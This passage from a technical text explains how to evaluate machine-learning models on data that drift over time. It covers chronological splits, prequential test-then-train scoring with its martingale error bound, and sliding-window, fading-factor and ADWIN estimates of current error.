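In the mine study, Platte and colleagues tested frozen models on recordings made 34 months after the training data. They returned with a phone that had not been on sale during the first campaign, carried by the person whose earlier recordings they had kept out of training. For the models that used all three components of the magnetic field, median precision was 0.656 on that person's original recordings and 0.422 on the new ones. Guessing would give 0.024.

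Other things had changed besides time. The team could reach only 42 of the 95 location classes, so the precision of 0.422 covers only those 42. The physical markers were gone, and when the team restored them using plans and landmarks, the boundaries between locations moved. Counting a neighbouring segment as correct raises the score to 0.636. Depending on the scoring, the change in the magnetic signatures lowered the score by 2 to 23 points. Platte and colleagues consider only the upper figure defensible, and even that may include an effect of the new phone's sensor.

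Holzinger and Colletti's tests cover much longer periods. In one, networks classify 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors, taken from 1905 to 2013, as male or female. Two of their convolutional networks, which analyze images by combining small local patterns, averaged about 93% on held-out portraits from the latest training years and about 79% on later years. The smallest network with no built-in assumptions about image structure scored 69.3% on the held-out portraits and 7.1 points lower on later years. These averages cover every combination of training cutoff and later year, so the gaps range from one year to many decades. On the most distant years, every model's accuracy was close to chance.

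They also predicted star ratings from product reviews written between 2014 and 2023, using squared error weighted so that every rating counts equally. For recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, the error rose from about 0.70 to 0.82 in the worst case. When these networks learned from only the earliest reviews, their error rose by 0.24.

For scientific abstracts the loss was small. The models had to sort papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subject categories. Holzinger and Colletti measured macro AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random paper from a category above a random paper from outside it, averaged over the categories. Scores began between 97% and 98%, and most models lost 2.7 to 3.4 points on later papers. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small loss to the task, which is close to recognising a paper's topic, and to the models' inputs, which came from a language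 model that had already learned the vocabulary. The metric may also contribute, since AUC depends only on how a model ranks papers and so does not count mistakes caused by a category becoming more or less common.

Their grid builds on the Wild-Time benchmark, whose results for ordinary training under Eval-Fix were as follows:

| Task | Held-out score, training years | Score, later years |
|---|---|---|
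| Sex of students in school portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject of scientific papers, from the title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The six losses average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% in their summary. Neither figure estimates the drop for a typical model, because they included only data sets with a substantial drop and, for each one, chose from a range of split dates the one with the largest gap. Even so, the loss on satellite images was only 4 points.

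A lower score on later data could also mean that the later examples are harder for any model. Yao and colleagues tested this by training models on both the earlier and the later periods, and concluded that the shift in the data caused the drop. They then tried 13 training methods, including several designed for changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

Holzinger and Colletti have since tested a full set of cutoffs instead of a single date and compared many more network designs. Their convolutional networks lost about 14 points on the portraits, compared with 18.5 in the earlier benchmark. The figures are not directly comparable because the networks and years differ, but the loss is large even when the split date is not chosen to maximise it. The two studies differ more on scientific papers. Accuracy fell by 7.8 points in the earlier benchmark, where a model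 had to choose among 172 subjects from the title alone, while AUC fell by about 3 points in the later study, which used seven categories and full abstracts.

### When the protocol changes the winner

A time-ordered test still leaves the evaluator several choices, and these can change which model scores best. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (Monahan and da Silva, 2026) compared two protocols for evaluating forecasts of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. It used daily measurements from 425 European and 365 American stations. At each station, three models forecast PM10 one to seven days ahead: one that repeated the last value, a classical statistical model (SARIMA), and a set of boosted decision trees (XGBoost).

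Both protocols scored forecasts from the start of each month in the last two years of the record. The static split fitted each model once, on the first 75% of the earlier data. At the median station, this left a gap between the training data and the test period of 637 days in Europe and 625 days in the United States. The rolling origin refitted the models every month. At 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones, the best model differed between the protocols for most of the seven forecast lengths.

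The age of the static split's training data explains little of the disagreement between the rankings. Monahan and da Silva measured how much the full rankings disagreed, on a scale where 0 is the same order, 1 is no agreement and 2 is a complete reversal. The European average was 0.801, and it fell only to 0.773 when they extended the static training data right up to the test period. The static models still went two years without a refit, while the others were refitted every month. Monahan and da Silva do not trace the remaining disagreement to a single cause.

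Many of the changes in the best model were probably between models of nearly equal quality. A statistical procedure that lists every model that might be best included all three in 65.3% of cases under the rolling origin, against 9.1% under the static split. Rankings also changed more at stations where the models' accuracies were close. Still, switching protocols had a much larger effect than small changes within a protocol. Moving the monthly refits by 15 days changed the best model at 4.9% of European stations, and moving the static cutoff by up to three months did so at 0.8%. With nine candidate models instead of three, switching protocols changed the best model at 60.2% of European stations.

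Cerqueira and colleagues used 62 real time series to test which protocol comes closer to a model's later accuracy, a question Monahan and da Silva did not address. They hid the last 30% of each series and used 11 methods to estimate a model's forecasting error from the first 70%. They then retrained the model on the full 70%, measured its actual error on the hidden part, and ranked the methods by how close their estimates were.

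A statistical test classed 31 of the 62 series as stationary, meaning that their average, their variance and the relation between neighbouring values did not change over time. Ordinary shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank on these series but was among the worst methods on the 31 non-stationary ones. The best methods on the non-stationary series were a single chronological split and what Cerqueira and colleagues call repeated holdout, which picks ten dates at random and, for each one, trains on a stretch before the date and tests on a shorter stretch after it.

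Across all 62 series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error and the time-ordered methods tended to overestimate it. Part of the overestimate probably arises because the time-ordered methods train on less data than the final model gets. In the block-by-block rolling origin, for example, the first model trains on only the first of the ten blocks. The single chronological split may have done well on the changing series because its test data come from the end of the known record, close to the hidden part.

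These results apply to forecasts of a single numerical series from its own past, with the true value available immediately. The methods' ranks varied widely from series to series. Someone with a different kind of data can repeat the procedure by hiding the last part of the record and checking which method would have predicted the error on that part. A series that has passed a stationarity test may still change later.

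### One split date gives one sample of drift

A chronological test measures performance after one particular date. A larger test set makes that measurement more precise, but it does not show what performance would have been after another date.

In the study of grid attacks, the eight split dates gave macro-F1 scores from 0.77 to 0.97 for the same kind of model on the same data. An evaluator who used only one date could have reported either extreme. Each test block had about 230 windows, so sampling error alone would account for a margin of roughly 4 points if the windows were independent. Hoque and colleagues report the average with its spread, 0.88 ± 0.06, and treat their single-split score of 0.80 as a pessimistic example.

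The test blocks for the eight dates overlap, so they are not eight independent samples. Each block covers 15% of the timeline, and only the second half was available for testing, so at most three separate blocks fit. With eight independent blocks, the standard error of the average would be 0.06/√8, or about 0.02. With three, it is 0.06/√3, or about 0.035. Even three separate blocks cover only a few minutes of recording per class, which is too little to measure changes that take months.

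Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as the gap between training and test dates grows, either. Yao and colleagues trained on portraits from before 1970 and found higher accuracy on those from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. Accuracy averaged 79.5% over the later years but was 63.1% in the worst period. A test that stopped in 1986 would have made the same model look worse than one that continued into the 1990s.

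The choice of test dates can also change how models rank. In an early version of their rolling-origin check, Monahan and da Silva shifted the calendar without keeping the scored days the same, and the rankings disagreed by 0.721, almost as much as between the two protocols. When they scored the same days before and after the shift, the disagreement fell to 0.230. A comparison therefore has to use the same test dates for every model, and a close result on one set of dates may reverse on another.

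More origins give more samples of drift, but only as many as the record is long enough to contain. Each origin also requires refitting the model, which limits how many an evaluator can use when the model is large. If a learner can update with little compute, the origin can move forward one example at a time, as in test-then-train evaluation.

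## How test-then-train evaluation works

Test-then-train evaluation is rolling-origin evaluation that moves forward one example at a time. It tests the current model on each example in the stream, then uses that example to help train the next model. In the temporal drift matrix, this is equivalent to making each period one example long and filling in the cells just to the right of the diagonal.

### The loop

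The evaluator starts with a model f_0, which may be untrained or trained on earlier data, and a total loss S = 0. At each step t = 1, 2, …, n, the evaluator does the following:

1. Receive the input x_t.
2. Predict its label with the current model, f_{t−1}.
3. Receive the true label y_t.
4. Add the loss of the prediction to S.
5. Update the model with the pair (x_t, y_t), which gives f_t.

The score after n steps is S/n, where S is the total loss. With zero-one loss, this is the error rate. The evaluator skips the training update when scoring a frozen model.

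Take a very simple learner that predicts the most common label so far, and predicts 0 when there is a tie or no data. On a stream with the labels 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the loop runs as follows:

| Step | Labels already seen | Prediction | True label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

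The learner makes two errors in five steps, an error rate of 40%. If the evaluator trained on each example before testing on it, the learner would get the first label right and its error rate would be 20%. The nearest-neighbour rule would make no errors.

The loop makes one prediction and one update per example. This takes little compute for a learner that adjusts its model slightly each time, but a learner that refits from scratch would have to refit for every example. In that case, the evaluator can work in blocks by predicting the next k examples with the current model, recording the k losses, and then training on the whole block. The *EvaluatePrequential* tool in scikit-multiflow lets the user set the block size and the number of examples the model trains on before scoring starts.

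The block size affects the score because the model becomes more out of date as it works through a block. In the moving-threshold example, the learner trails the true threshold by 0.01 and is 89.2% accurate. If it updated only every 100 steps, it would trail by 0.01 at the start of each block and 0.109 at the end, and its average accuracy would be 85.2%.

### Dawid's prequential principle

The statistician Philip Dawid set out the idea behind the loop in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). He called the approach prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), give its central rule, the weak prequential principle, under which a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts it actually issued and the outcomes that followed.

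Suppose a weather forecaster gives a probability of rain every morning. Comparing the average of these probabilities with the share of days on which it rained respects the principle that a score should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes. Now suppose the forecaster uses a probability model of the whole month. Before the month begins, that model already implies a probability of rain on the 30th, but the forecaster revises it daily and issues a different figure on the morning of the 30th. Scoring the forecaster on the earlier figure violates the principle, because the forecaster never issued it. Two forecasters who issue the same forecasts all month must get the same score, even if their models differ.

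The principle applies to more than learning algorithms. Dawid and Vovk allow for forecasters who have no model or strategy, and in Dawid's slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, a forecast can be a single value, an action or a probability distribution. But Dawid requires the forecaster to issue each forecast before the outcome is known, a rule he calls "No peeping".

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists several forecasts for each game of baseball's 2019 World Series, which the Washington Nationals won by four games to three. The Brier loss, a common score for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Over the seven games, the average loss was 0.302 for the website FiveThirtyEight and 0.295 for betting odds. An imaginary fan who gave the Nationals a 60% to 80% chance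 in every game would have had a loss of 0.274, and someone who always said 50% would have had 0.25. This ranking is the correct record of those seven games, however the fan arrived at the numbers, but seven games are far too few to show whether the fan is a better forecaster.

In cross-validation, example A helps train the model that predicts example B, and B helps train the model that predicts A. In *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid calls the resulting optimism indirect substitution bias. Prequential evaluation avoids this bias because only the earlier example can help predict the later one.

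### Progressive validation and stream-learning software

Machine-learning researchers arrived at much the same procedure while looking for a way to waste less data. A holdout set of m examples gives a good error estimate, but the learner never trains on those examples. In *Beating the Hold-Out* (1999), Blum, Kalai and Langford proposed progressive validation, in which the learner is tested on each example in the set and then immediately trains on it. They proved that the resulting estimate has the same error margin as one from a holdout set of m examples.

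They tested the method on an artificial problem with many yes-or-no features, one of which always matches the label. Their learner discards every feature that has ever disagreed with a label and takes a majority vote among the rest. Its accuracy stays near 50% until only a few features are left, then rises quickly, so a few extra training examples make a large difference. Progressive validation with 5 initial training examples and 10 test examples gave a lower true error, and a more accurate estimate of it, than training on 9 examples and testing on a holdout set of 10.

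Gama and colleagues brought the prequential error into the evaluation of stream learners, and the software package MOA implements most of their methods. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) describes prequential and test-then-train protocols as frequently used for data streams. CapyMOA, a newer package that builds on MOA, has an evaluation function that returns an average over the whole stream so far and an average over a recent window. Its documentation calls the first "test-then-train" and the second "windowed prequential", but other authors use the two names interchangeably.

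### What the average estimates

Each loss in the loop comes from a different model and, if the stream drifts, from a different distribution. The average of these losses still estimates a well-defined quantity, and the proof needs no assumption about how the distribution changes.

Let H_{t−1} stand for everything that happened before step t, including all earlier examples and any random choices by the learner. Once H_{t−1} is known, the model f_{t−1} is fixed. The next example comes from P_t and had no part in building the model, so the expected value of its loss L_t is

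E[ L_t | H_{t−1} ] = R_t(f_{t−1})

Given the past, the expected value of the loss L_t is R_t(f_{t−1}), the risk of the model in use at step t on the distribution in force at step t. The difference D_t = L_t − R_t(f_{t−1}) therefore has mean zero given the past. A running sum of such differences is called a martingale. Like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair games, the sum has an expected change of zero at the next step, whatever has happened so far.

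The remaining task is to show that the sum is unlikely to drift far from zero. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then D_t lies in an interval of length 1, given the past. A standard result called Hoeffding's lemma then gives, for any number λ,

E[ exp(λD_t) | H_{t−1} ] ≤ exp(λ²/8)

The exponential of λ(D_1 + … + D_n) is a product of n factors, one for each step. Given everything before step n, the last factor has an expected value of at most exp(λ²/8). This limit is the same for every possible past, so it can be taken outside the expectation as a constant. Repeating the argument for step n − 1, then n − 2, and so on back to the first step gives

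E[ exp(λ(D_1 + … + D_n)) ] ≤ exp(nλ²/8)

By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds a given value with probability at most its mean divided by that value. The probability that the sum is at least na is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λna). This is smallest at λ = 4a, where it equals exp(−2na²). The same limit applies to a sum of −na or less, so the two together have probability at most 2·exp(−2na²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for a shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

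| (L_1 + … + L_n)/n − (R_1(f_0) + … + R_n(f_{n−1}))/n | ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The score is therefore close to the average risk of the models the learner used, each measured while in use. The margin is the same as for a holdout set of n examples, which is 1.4 points at 95% confidence for n = 10,000. Gama and colleagues calculate from Hoeffding's bound that a margin of one point requires 18,444 examples, and the derivation shows that this number also holds under drift. For the seven World Series games, the margin is 0.51, many times larger than any difference between the forecasters.

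The bound holds whether the threshold in the example drifts, jumps or stays fixed, and even if every label flips overnight. Choe and Ramdas derive a similar result for the difference between two forecasters. They present it as a game in which a player called Reality chooses the distribution of the next outcome, possibly after seeing both forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) uses the same kind of proof for outcomes that the prediction itself influences.

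The examples do not have to be independent either, but dependence changes what R_t means. In the mine recordings, consecutive windows can be almost identical, and the learner receives the correct location of each window before it predicts the next. The average loss is then a valid estimate of the risk for a user who has just been told where the walker was a fiftieth of a second ago. Most users of such a system never receive that information.

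The bound is guaranteed only if the evaluator fixes the number of examples n in advance, not if they watch the running average and stop when it looks good. Choe and Ramdas construct somewhat wider intervals, called confidence sequences, that hold simultaneously at every step, so the evaluator can stop at any time.

Blum and colleagues prove their bound for examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution. They start from the usual proof for a holdout set, where the differences D_t are independent because the model never changes. In progressive validation, the differences are dependent because the first test example influences every later model. They point out that the test example at step t is still independent of the model it tests, and that the limit on the expected value of exp(λD_t) holds whichever model that is. This step uses only the distribution at time t, so it still holds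 when the distribution changes between steps.

Blum and colleagues interpret the average as the error of a combined model that picks one of the n models at random for each new prediction. This interpretation is correct for a fixed distribution but fails when the distribution changes. On the moving threshold, the learner's average accuracy over steps 0 to 199 is 89.2%, but a random choice among those 200 models would be only 81.2% accurate at step 200, because most of them are out of date.

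Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile go further in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, assuming a fixed distribution. If the models' average risk is low, at least one model must have a risk that low, and they give a method for finding such a model by testing each one on the examples that came after it. Under drift, the average can be low even if no single model performs well now. In the moving-threshold example, each of the learner's models was 89.2% accurate when it was current, but the one from step 0 is 73.2% accurate at step 200.

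### From past error to future error

The last model, f_n, would make the next prediction, but it is the only model the loop has trained and never tested. The score averages the losses of earlier models, so it is not an estimate of f_n's risk. On a stable stream, the average usually overstates f_n's error because it includes mistakes from when the learner had seen little data. Averaging only recent losses reduces this problem. On a drifting stream, the average can be too high or too low.

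The score is not an estimate of future risk either. Let A be the average risk of the models used over the n past steps, and let B be the average risk of the models that the learner will use over the next h steps. Then

score − B = [ score − A ] + [ A − B ]

The martingale bound limits the first bracket. Nothing in the past data limits the second, as the example of two worlds with identical pasts showed. Using the score as a forecast means assuming the learner's average error will be about the same in the future as in the past.

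This is a weaker assumption than stable data. If the data are stable and the learner has stopped improving, its error is stable too. But the error can also be stable while the data change, as the moving threshold shows. The table compares the frozen model with the updating learner over 200 steps of the loop.

| | Frozen model | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Test-then-train accuracy, steps 0–199 | 82.0% | 89.2% |
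| Accuracy at step 200 | 74.0% | 89.2% |
| Average accuracy, steps 200–399 | 66.0% | 89.2% |

Both models are tested under the same drift, and the loop measures their past accuracy correctly. As a forecast for the next 200 steps, the frozen model's score is 16 points too high. The learner's score is exactly right because the learner always trails the threshold by the same distance, even though the threshold has moved by 0.2 and will move by another 0.2. Hanneke and colleagues prove a more general version of this relationship, in which the limit on a learner's error increases with the speed of the drift.

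The assumption fails when the drift changes speed or the learner stops keeping up. Suppose the learner always uses the threshold from ten steps ago, so it trails by 0.01. If the drift becomes twice as fast, the learner trails by 0.02 and its accuracy falls to 88.4%. If the threshold jumps up by an extra 0.2, accuracy falls to 73.2% for ten steps and then returns to 89.2%, so the average over the hundred steps after the jump is 87.6%. The frozen model would permanently lose a further 16 points. The forecast is less sensitive to the size of a jump when the learner recovers quickly, but frequent jumps would still lower accuracy. The evaluator therefore has to judge whether jumps will become more frequent.

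A model with a stable test-then-train score may also have stopped working on old data, which matters if earlier conditions are likely to return. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) combines the loop with held-out test sets, one for each distribution in the stream. It saves a copy of the model after every drift and later tests the copies on all the sets to measure how much each model has forgotten.

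### Order, tuning and updates

The examples have to go through the loop in the order the system would have met them. If an evaluator shuffles the moving-threshold examples from steps 0 to 200, a learner that fits a single threshold settles near 0.6 and scores about 86%. In the original order, the learner that tracks the threshold scores 89.2%. Shuffling turns the stream into a stable mixture with no drift to track. The martingale bound still holds for the shuffled stream, but nobody will use the model on such a stream. Sorting a file by customer or label causes the opposite problem by creating drift that was never there.

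Any step that prepares the data can also bring in later information. If an analyst divides a shop's daily sales by the largest figure in the file, a scaled value of 0.5 in the first month shows that sales will at some point be twice as high. The same happens when the analyst fills gaps with averages over the whole file or picks the most useful features using all the labels. Doing this work inside the loop, using only the data that has arrived so far, avoids the problem. The tutorial slides *3 Pipelines* treat cleaning, preprocessing and the model as one trainable unit, which processes each new example, predicts its label and then trains.

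Tuning is harder to do without leaking future labels, because evaluators often run a learner through the whole stream with many settings and report the best score. The learner's settings at step 1 then depend on labels from step n, so the expected loss given the past no longer equals the model's risk, and the first step of the derivation fails. As an extreme example, if the labels are coin flips and an evaluator tries 1,000 settings that all guess independently, every setting has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will score about 66% on a stream of 100 examples and about 51.6% on 10,000. If the evaluator lists k settings in advance, the wider margin that covers k models on a holdout set works here too.

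Even on a long stream, tuning has another problem, because the best setting for past data may depend on facts that nobody knew at the time. Suppose the moving-threshold learner adds a fixed correction to its threshold. Someone who has seen the whole stream would set the correction to 0.01 and report 90% accuracy, but nobody had a reason to choose that number at step 0. If the true threshold stops moving, the correction overshoots and accuracy falls to 89.2%, while the learner without it rises to 90%.

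Pfahringer (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compares 14 drift detectors, which raise an alarm when a stream changes, on seven real data sets. The paper finds that studies of these detectors often don't make clear how they chose their settings. It recommends choosing the settings on all the data sets except one and testing on the one left out, which keeps later labels from the test stream out of the tuning. This procedure assumes that settings which work on the other streams will suit the test stream, which is doubtful if the streams drift at very different speeds.

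An evaluator with only one stream can tune on an initial stretch and start scoring after it, or make tuning part of the learner. Dawid's slides include a forecasting system that, at each step, uses the model with the best record so far. Similarly, an evaluator can run all k settings side by side, use the one with the lowest past loss for the next prediction, and score only that prediction. The choice at step t then depends only on earlier data, so the martingale bound applies to the whole system without any correction for k. This takes k times as much computation as running one setting.

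Finally, the deployed system has to update the way the tested one did. The loop gives the learner each label immediately after the prediction, so a system that waits weeks for labels or updates less often will do worse. For example, if a learner scores 89.2% with an update at every step and loses 0.08 points per step without updates, it would average 85.2% when updated every hundred steps. If it were released and never updated, its accuracy would fall to 81.2% after 100 steps. For a model that nobody will update, the evaluator should leave the update step out of the loop. The score then describes a frozen model, whose accuracy depends on its age.

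## How much of the past to average

Test-then-train evaluation produces one loss per example, and the evaluator has to decide which losses to average. The standard score averages every loss since the start of the stream, so it can be far from the current model's expected loss on current data, which is usually what people want to know.

### The average over the whole stream

Suppose one example arrives at each step of the moving-threshold stream, and an evaluator scores the frozen model up to step 200. The full average is 82%, as before, but the model's current accuracy is 74%. The average over the last 20 steps is about 75%. The gap between the full average and current accuracy widens as the stream continues. At step 400, the full average is 74% and current accuracy is 58%.

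When a learner is improving, the full average has the opposite fault and overstates the current error. On a stable stream, for example, a learner's error on the t-th example might be 10% plus 40%/√t, which falls towards a floor of 10%. On the 10,000th example its error is 10.4%, but the average over all 10,000 is 10.8% because it includes the learner's early mistakes. More data does not correct this, since the average stays about twice as far above the floor as the learner's current error. The average over only the last 1,000 examples is 10.41%.

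Gama and colleagues prove that the error averaged over the whole stream is never below the error averaged over a recent window, but their proof assumes that the learner's error only falls. The frozen model shows the reverse, with an error of 18% over the whole stream and 25% over the last 20 steps. The full average therefore overstates the current error of an improving learner and understates that of a worsening model.

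The full average also responds slowly to a sudden change. If a model's error jumps from 10% to 30% after 32,000 examples, the average has risen only to 10.6% a thousand examples after the jump. It takes 32,000 examples after the jump to get halfway to the new level.

When the data distribution does not change, there are alternatives to discarding old losses. *OEUVRE* (2025) estimates the current model's expected loss by combining evaluations from consecutive steps. It relies on the learner being stable, meaning that a single example changes its predictions only slightly, and its guarantees apply to i.i.d. data. For drifting data, most evaluators use some form of forgetting.

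### Sliding windows and fading factors

A sliding window averages only the most recent w losses. If e_k is the loss on example k, the estimate after example i is

P_w(i) = (e_{i−w+1} + … + e_i) / w

The evaluator keeps the last w losses and their sum S. When a new loss arrives, the evaluator adds it to S, subtracts the loss from w steps ago, and overwrites that old loss with the new one. Each update takes the same short time for any window size, but memory use grows with w.

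A fading factor α, a number just below 1, reduces the weight of every older loss at each step. The evaluator keeps two running numbers, both starting at 0:

S(i) = e_i + α · S(i−1)

N(i) = 1 + α · N(i−1)

P_α(i) = S(i) / N(i)

With a fading factor α, a loss from k steps ago has weight α^k, and N is the sum of the weights, which approaches 1/(1 − α). When α = 0.995, a loss from 3,000 examples ago has a weight of about 0.0000003. The losses in the previous section's five-step example were 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, which average 40%. A window of three gives 33%, and a fading factor of 0.5, far smaller than anyone would use in practice, gives 0.3125/1.9375, or 16%.

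Gama and colleagues consider the fading factor's small memory a strong advantage. For a single stream the saving is trivial, because a window of 10,000 zero-one losses fits into 1,250 bytes. The saving matters for a company that tracks a separate score for each of a million users, because windows of that size would take over a gigabyte.

The two methods are otherwise closely related. The average age of the losses, weighted by their influence, is (w − 1)/2 for a window and α/(1 − α) for a fading factor. If the losses are independent with equal variance, the variance of the estimate is that of a single loss divided by w for the window, and multiplied by (1 − α)/(1 + α) for the fading factor. Both pairs match when

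w = (1 + α) / (1 − α)

A fading factor of 0.999 therefore corresponds to a window of 1,999 examples. Under steady drift, the two averages have the same lag and the same noise, but they respond differently to a sudden jump. The fading average covers half the jump after 693 examples, compared with 1,000 for the window. After 1,999 examples, the window has covered the whole jump, while the fading average has covered only 86% of it.

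Increasing w or α makes the estimate less noisy but slower to respond to change, a trade-off that *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) also describes for fading factors. Gama and colleagues give a precision of 3% for a window of 1,000 losses and 1% for a window of 10,000. These figures are half-widths. With 1,000 losses, the 95% interval extends 3.2 points either side of the estimate when the error rate is near 50%, and about 1.9 points when it is 10%.

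Their proofs cover only stationary streams with independent examples. They show that if a learner's error approaches the Bayes error, the windowed estimate converges to the Bayes error and the fading estimate approximately does. The window has to be large, because a fixed-size window always leaves some sampling error. In their tests on four stationary artificial streams, the choice of window size or fading factor made little difference. They call the choice critical on changing streams.

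An evaluator can also restart the calculation periodically. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) did this with confidence sequences for the difference between an old model and its update, which should miss the true value at most 5% of the time. When the data changed in short bursts, a sequence that was never restarted missed the moving average 15.6% of the time. Restarting every 2,000 examples and covering only the average within each window reduced this to 6.5%, and the excess over 5% came from bursts shorter than the window. A shorter window would follow the changes more closely but would need more labels.

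### Detecting a change

Gama and colleagues tested the estimates on changing data by using them to detect drift. They took four artificial streams from the MOA software and made the distribution change abruptly, after 128,000 examples in the LED stream and after 32,000 in the others. They used two versions of the Hoeffding tree. One predicted the most common class in each branch, and the other could use naive Bayes, a simple probability rule. They ran each combination ten times.

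The detector was the Page-Hinkley test. At every step, it takes the current error estimate, subtracts the mean of all estimates so far and an allowance of 0.1, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest previous value by 100. If the estimate jumped to 30 percentage points above its mean and stayed there, the total would grow by 0.2 per example and the alarm would come after 500 examples. The table shows the average number of examples between the change and the alarm.

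| Stream and type of tree | Full average | Window of 1,000 | Window of 5,000 | α = 0.997 | α = 0.9994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED, common class | missed | 2,542 | 6,419 | 2,155 | 6,103 |
| LED, naive Bayes | missed | 725 | 2,162 | 486 | 1,183 |
| RBF, common class | missed | 3,765 | 9,198 (2 runs missed) | 3,632 | 9,818 (1 run missed) |
| RBF, naive Bayes | missed | 1,617 | 4,899 | 1,416 | 3,369 |
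| Random tree, common class | missed | 1,157 | 3,859 | 911 | 2,365 |
| Random tree, naive Bayes | missed | 1,054 | 3,507 | 800 | 2,068 |
| Waveform, common class | missed | 1,637 | 5,152 | 1,456 | 3,874 |
| Waveform, naive Bayes | 19,698 | 1,069 | 3,133 | 836 | 1,931 |

With the full average, the test missed the change in seven of the eight cases and took almost 20,000 examples to detect it in the eighth, because the full average responds slowly to a change. If the error rises by 30 points after 32,000 examples, the full average takes another 16,000 to rise by 10 points, and the total cannot start to grow until then. A learner that keeps training may well have recovered before that point. With forgetting, across five window sizes and five fading factors, the test missed the change in 7 of 800 runs, all on the RBF stream with the simpler tree, and raised no false alarms.

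Gama and colleagues also report some evidence that fading factors detect change faster than windows. Much of the difference comes from how they paired the settings. A fading factor of 0.997 corresponds to a window of about 670, so it should react faster than the window of 1,000 they compared it with. In the most closely matched pair, a fading factor of 0.999 and a window of 2,000, the fading factor was faster in four cases and slower in four.

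They then applied the test to the ratio of a short-term error estimate to a long-term one. This shortened the delays to between about 200 and 1,250 examples, but made the test less reliable. With windows of 1,000 and 5,000, it raised false alarms in 15 of 80 runs. With fading factors of 0.997 and 0.9994, it raised no false alarms but missed the change in 6 runs.

Forgetting old losses is useful for more than quick detection. In *Experimenting with prequential variations for data stream learning evaluation*, Hidalgo, Maciel and Barros (2019) compared the variants by how closely they matched a learner's real accuracy on streams with drift, focusing more on accuracy over the whole stream than on quick detection. They recommend the sliding window.

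### ADWIN

An evaluator who uses a fixed window must guess how fast the data will change. Bifet and Gavaldà point out in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams* that there may be no right size, because a stream can combine sudden changes, gradual changes and long stable periods. Their algorithm, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), keeps the longest window whose losses are statistically consistent with an unchanged average.

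ADWIN adds each new loss to its window of n losses and considers ways to split the window into an older part with n₀ losses and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, it discards the older part. Bifet, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Online Evaluation of Big Data Stream Classifiers*, give the threshold as

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

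If the expected loss has not changed within the window, ADWIN shrinks the window at a given step with probability at most δ, which is a parameter of the algorithm. If the expected averages of the two parts differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN discards the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. ADWIN stores the window in compressed form, so its memory use and time per example grow only with the logarithm of the window's length.

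Suppose the window holds 10,000 losses when the error jumps by 20 points, and δ is 0.05. If the averages match their expected values, ADWIN drops the old losses after about 173 new ones. The 95% guarantee that it will drop them applies only after about 730 new losses, when the 20-point difference exceeds twice ADWIN's threshold ε.

Slow drift is harder to detect. When the frozen model's error rises by 0.08 points per step, the averages of the two halves of the window differ by 8 points at step 200, but a cut requires a difference of 31 points. ADWIN would normally keep every loss, so its estimate would be the full average of 82%, 8 points above the model's actual accuracy. The difference between the halves would still be slightly too small for a cut at step 500, when the moving threshold reaches the top of the input range. With 100 examples per step, ADWIN would make its first cut at about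 step 120.

Short streams cause similar trouble in practice. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) used three drift detectors to decide when to update a neural network that forecasts cloud computing workloads: ADWIN, the Page-Hinkley test and DDM, which monitors a model's error rate. On test streams of 301 steps, the network did no better with any of these detectors than with no updates, in all four kinds of drift tested. Updating on a fixed schedule, such as every eight steps, did help.

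Bifet and colleagues compared ADWIN with fixed windows on the Electricity data set, which has 45,312 examples from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia. The task is to predict whether the price will be above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. They plotted the accuracy of a Hoeffding tree, averaged over windows of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The curve fluctuated strongly with the 100-example window and was smooth with the 10,000-example window. The 1,000-example window gave the curve most similar to ADWIN's.

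That similarity does not show that either curve is right, because nobody knows the tree's true accuracy at each moment on real data. A second test, which provides a better check, compared the estimates with a holdout evaluation on a stream of a million examples. ADWIN followed the holdout accuracy closely, while the window of 100 fluctuated and the window of 10,000 lagged behind.

They conclude that with ADWIN the evaluator doesn't have to choose a window size, and that ADWIN's choice is provably optimal. The theorem they state is weaker than that, since it limits only false cuts and missed differences between parts of the window. They acknowledge that if the expected loss oscillates wildly, the window's average may be far from the current expected loss, even when the window is long.

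### The best window under steady drift

How long the window should be depends on how quickly the model's risk changes and how many labels arrive. Han and colleagues bound the error of a windowed estimate by adding a drift term and a sampling term. Let R_j be the model's risk at step j, let the window cover the last k steps with n losses between 0 and 1, and let σ² be their average variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the windowed average differs from the current risk R_t by at most

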